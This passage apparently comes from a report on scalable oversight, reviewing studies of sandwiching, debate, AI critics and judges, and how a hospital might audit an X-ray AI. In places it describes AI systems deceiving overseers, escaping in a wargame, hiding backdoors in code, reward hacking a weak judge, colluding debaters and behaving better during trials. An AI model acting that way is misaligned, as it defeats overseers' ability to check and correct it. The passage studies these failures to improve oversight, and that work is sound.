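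Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, and known answers replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too long to read in that time.

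| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but the experiment was easier than an audit because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn when to trust the model. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task, who had done far better than the others without help. A sandwiching test needs people who lack the relevant knowledge, but these exclusions also removed the two people the model was least likely to help.

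In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This strategy can get more answers right than either the person or the model would alone, but it doesn't show that the person can tell when the model is wrong. It also stops helping when the model knows everything the person knows.

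In their own experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model's first answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by always copying its first answer. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had initially got wrong. In 40 of those cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

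### A model of the gap between overseer and system

Sandwiching tests one method on one model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how the chance that oversight succeeds changes as the capability gap between the system and its overseer grows. They describe oversight as a game, with AI models in both roles, between a Guard that tries to catch the system misbehaving and a Houdini that tries to get past the Guard.

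The calculation starts with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*,

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is rated 200 points lower, and 9% when it is rated 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues give each AI model a separate rating for each role in each game, based on its results against the other models. They then relate these ratings to the model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and its game rating stays flat. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line until the model plays perfectly, which happens quickly in noughts and crosses. If the Guards' line is steeper than the Houdinis', oversight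 gets easier as both improve.

The last step allows for oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for a model stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. For example, suppose a model with a general rating of 1,000 must oversee one rated 1,400, and each extra point of general rating adds one point in either role. Suppose also that the game favours Guards, so a Houdini's game rating is 400 points below that of an equally able Guard. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time, because the two models' game ratings are equal. With an intermediate model rated 1,200, the Guard wins each stage 76% of the time, and both stages succeed 58% of the time. A third stage lowers the figure to 56%, because one more stage can fail. If the game favours neither role, adding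 stages only lowers the success rate, from 9% for direct oversight to 6% for two stages.

Engels and colleagues measured the lines for four games, then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above its first overseer, using the best number of stages.

| Game | The Guard's task | Role that gained more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
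| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story that another model narrates | Guard | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate is hardly better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's higher score does not by itself show that it works better.

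These percentages are rough guesses about real oversight. The strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the observed range. The models were also much weaker than today's. The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. In the code game, the stated rules include no penalty for flagging a harmless program, so a Guard with a very high false-alarm rate could do well. The backdoors were often obvious to people too.

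The staged calculation also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its Guard has won, and that a failure at one stage doesn't make failure at the next more likely. No humans play in any of the games. The model is most useful for showing the need to measure whether the overseer or the system gains more from each improvement in AI. It also shows how quickly the chance of avoiding any failure falls over repeated releases, even when the success rate for each is decent. If oversight fails for one new version in ten, a supplier that releases a version every month has a 48% chance of getting through seven months without a failure.

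### Debates in front of human judges

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing model points it out. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

Debate showed promising early results when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked people about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of AI judges, while making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it.

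The hospital's auditor, by contrast, can read all 300 pages and still not understand them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks where weaker AI models judged debaters who had no extra information. Debate still beat a single adviser, but on those tasks it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Two later studies included human judges with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image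 molecules). About half started with a false belief about the subject.

| Human judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% alone, 78% with help | 60% alone, 88% with help |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Debate helped in all three experiments, but a single adviser didn't help in the two later ones. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, only 49% kept their answer.

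After a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues' judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The result is a real improvement for people who began with false beliefs, but it is a poor basis for approving a medical device. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

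The single-adviser comparison also favours debate more than real use would, because a commercial AI model is right far more than half the time. An auditor choosing a method should ask whether it is more accurate than simply believing the model. Recchia and colleagues' participants did not beat that baseline. The half who read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it did better than the rest on questions the model had got wrong, but not clearly better overall.

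### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

The best result with human judges came from a more modest kind of help, dividing the work between people and an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of people was right about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's reported confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest was right 89.3% of the time.

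The researchers then tried different kinds of AI help on the 280 hard sentences. Showing people the fact-checker's search results and selected quotes helped when its verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict made people follow its mistakes, as doctors also do with AI advice. Showing a case for each side, as in a debate, made no clear difference. With quotes alone, people and the machine together reached 91.3% accuracy.

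By these figures, about 170 sentences would still have the wrong verdict, and no person would look at roughly 125 of them because the fact-checker was confident about those. Sending only the doubtful cases to people is efficient, but the auditor also needs to check a sample of the confident ones.

The benefit didn't last either. After more practice, individuals were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. The quotes no longer helped them on the hard sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them worse. A hospital that tests its auditors with an AI assistant would therefore need to retest them as they improve and whenever the assistant changes.

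### AI critics and AI auditors

An AI critic lists possible flaws in a piece of work. The AI conference AAAI-26 tried this on papers submitted to it, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on 5,834 survey responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but found that the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble judging which problems mattered most. The survey measured preferences, which may not match how many errors the reviews caught.

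Planting errors in papers gives a better measure. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is a serious weakness for checking evaluation reports, which often leave out how long the testers had or who paid them. A person with a checklist could catch many such gaps without technical skill.

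Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and other work suggests they can vary a lot. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three AI models check the same 300 solutions to science problems for right answers that came from a shortcut. Claude flagged 25.8% of them, Gemini 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, so an auditor using GPT-5.2 would have had about 60 more solutions to look into than one using either of the others. A different sort of checker, which looks for mistaken steps, was right about only 42% of the solutions it flagged as shortcuts.

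AI judges can also be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judging models made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer.

AI agents can also carry out audits. They had mixed success in the AuditBench tests of Sheshadri and colleagues, and probably did better than people on Redwood Research's records of sabotaged projects. In both tests the organisers knew the right answers, so they could discard the false leads. In a real audit, somebody has to pick out the false leads without knowing the answers.

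Some of an AI agent's findings are much easier to check than others. If the agent reports that the X-ray program fails on pictures from portable scanners, the hospital can run the program on 200 such pictures and have a radiologist read them. This check doesn't require anyone to trust the agent or understand how it produced the finding. If the agent reports that it found nothing, the hospital has no equivalent check and must rely on what it knows about the agent's detection rate.

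A critic may also have reasons to exaggerate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without a critic, it soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When the same model also played a critic that attacked its answers, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. But in early trials without a length limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but reduced clarity somewhat. An auditor who receives a 40-page AI critique could reasonably ask for the most important mistake and a way to reproduce it.

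### Why an AI assistant may share the system's blind spots

The assistant and the system it examines have probably learned from much of the same text, by similar methods. The assistant may even be a copy of the system. Both may accept a common mistake that appeared in their training data. If both learned to write what people like to read, the assistant may also overrate a fluent argument. An assistant also tends to miss faults in work it couldn't do itself, as *Right Answer, Wrong Method* found with its AI auditors. The two could also deliberately collude, as Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might do to deceive the judge.

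There is good evidence that AI judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one judging model was confident and wrong, and compared its answers with the median verdict of three other judges, made by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The median was the same wrong answer in 82 cases. "Wrong" means different from the answer in the test data, and some of those answers may be mistaken, so the true number of shared mistakes could be smaller.

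*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between jurors' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the jurors always fail together. The correlation was at least 0.94 for juries made up of a single Qwen3 model and about 0.7 for juries made up of a single MiniMax model. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so adding a model from another company helps less than one might expect.

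Litvak's results seem to show the opposite, since pooling the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. The results probably differ because the opinions were combined differently. Litvak counted an error as found if any system mentioned it, while a jury takes the majority or median answer and discards a correct minority view. A hospital with five AI assistants would do better to follow up everything that any of them flags than to take the majority answer, provided it has the resources to check the false alarms.

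If the assistants do discuss their findings, using different models helps. Carro and colleagues let panels of seven AI judges deliberate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models, while it went from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of a single model, a drop that could be due to chance. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

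### Does AI help solve the problem or move it?

The optimistic view is that auditors' skill can rise as fast as the systems improve, because auditors can use the same improvements. In three of Engels and colleagues' four games, the Guards gained more from general ability than the Houdinis did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which larger models were also better critics. With a critic's help, Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed accurate while the model it was judging became more capable than the judge. The auditor doesn't have to understand a 300-page argument if an assistant can show her the page with the mistake. An organiser can also test an AI assistant on thousands of planted flaws, which would be too many for a human auditor.

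The pessimistic view is that the hospital now has to judge the assistant, and is no better placed to do that than to judge the X-ray program. Planted flaws can't fully test the assistant, because they can't include the kinds nobody has thought of. The research that found larger models to be better critics also found their work harder to criticise, so the two effects may cancel out. In the code game, attackers gained more than defenders. Sandwiching won't work for systems that surpass the experts either, because nobody can score the result.

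Both views seem right about different parts of an audit. When a claimed flaw is easy to confirm, as in much practical auditing, even an untrustworthy assistant is useful, and the hospital gains from every improvement in AI. But when the assistant reports no flaws, that report is only as reliable as the assistant, so the competence problem has moved from the auditor to the assistant. These experiments don't show that people can recognise a well-hidden flaw in work beyond their understanding when their assistant has missed it too.

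### What an institution can do when it still falls short

An institution whose auditors can't judge a system, even with AI help, still has several choices.

One option is to narrow the claim. An auditor who can't confirm that the X-ray program is safe may still be able to confirm that this version found at least 90% of the pneumonia cases that two radiologists confirmed at this hospital in March. Radiologists and a statistician can check that without reading the 300-page argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a way to think about which claims are narrow enough. It studies people who check a model's claims in rounds, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If those figures are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time, and three independent rounds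 at most 2.7% of the time. Nobody could estimate either figure for the 300-page argument as a whole. Patients and managers may read a narrow certificate as a broad one, so the auditor should list on it what it doesn't cover.

An overseer can require a simpler system, so that ordinary experts can find its faults. The case for this is strongest for tasks like predicting reoffending, where a short checklist is enough. Reading X-rays is harder to simplify, and a hospital that insisted on a simpler system might miss more pneumonia. A middle course is to let an AI model design the program by any method, as long as people can inspect the result.

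One option is to limit deployment. If a system reads 100 medical images a day, a failure rate of 0.3%, which even a thousand tests without a failure can't rule out, would mean about two failures a week, and a radiologist could reread every image. A small trial limits the harm and produces evidence that no audit could supply in advance. It works badly when a single failure would be a disaster or when harm takes years to appear. A system that can recognise a trial might also behave better during it.

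The hospital can assemble a mixed team. This is probably the best first step when the necessary knowledge exists but no one person has all of it, though a team won't help with a fault that none of its members could recognise. Jain and colleagues got their best accuracy by giving people the cases where the machine was weak, and Carro and colleagues got theirs by combining separate votes. The members should form their opinions before they see each other's or the AI's. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who saw the same AI critique of a paper gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Seeing the same critique first could make the team's opinions less independent, so the hospital would gain less from paying for four of them.

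Finally, the auditor can decline to give an opinion. This avoids false reassurance and makes clear to the supplier that it must produce better evidence. Declining selectively can also make the remaining opinions more reliable. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. When they were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time, but such judgments were only 28% of the total.

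An auditor who is paid only for a verdict will find it hard to decline to give one, so the contract should set the same fee whether or not she does. It should also specify what happens if she declines, because if the hospital goes ahead anyway, declining has the same effect as a clean report.

An auditor can combine these choices. For the X-ray program, she could certify the detection rate she measured at this hospital, decline to give an opinion on the 300-page argument, and recommend a three-month trial in which a radiologist also reads every image. When the supplier's model writes a new version of the program, the certificate would lapse and the trial would start again.
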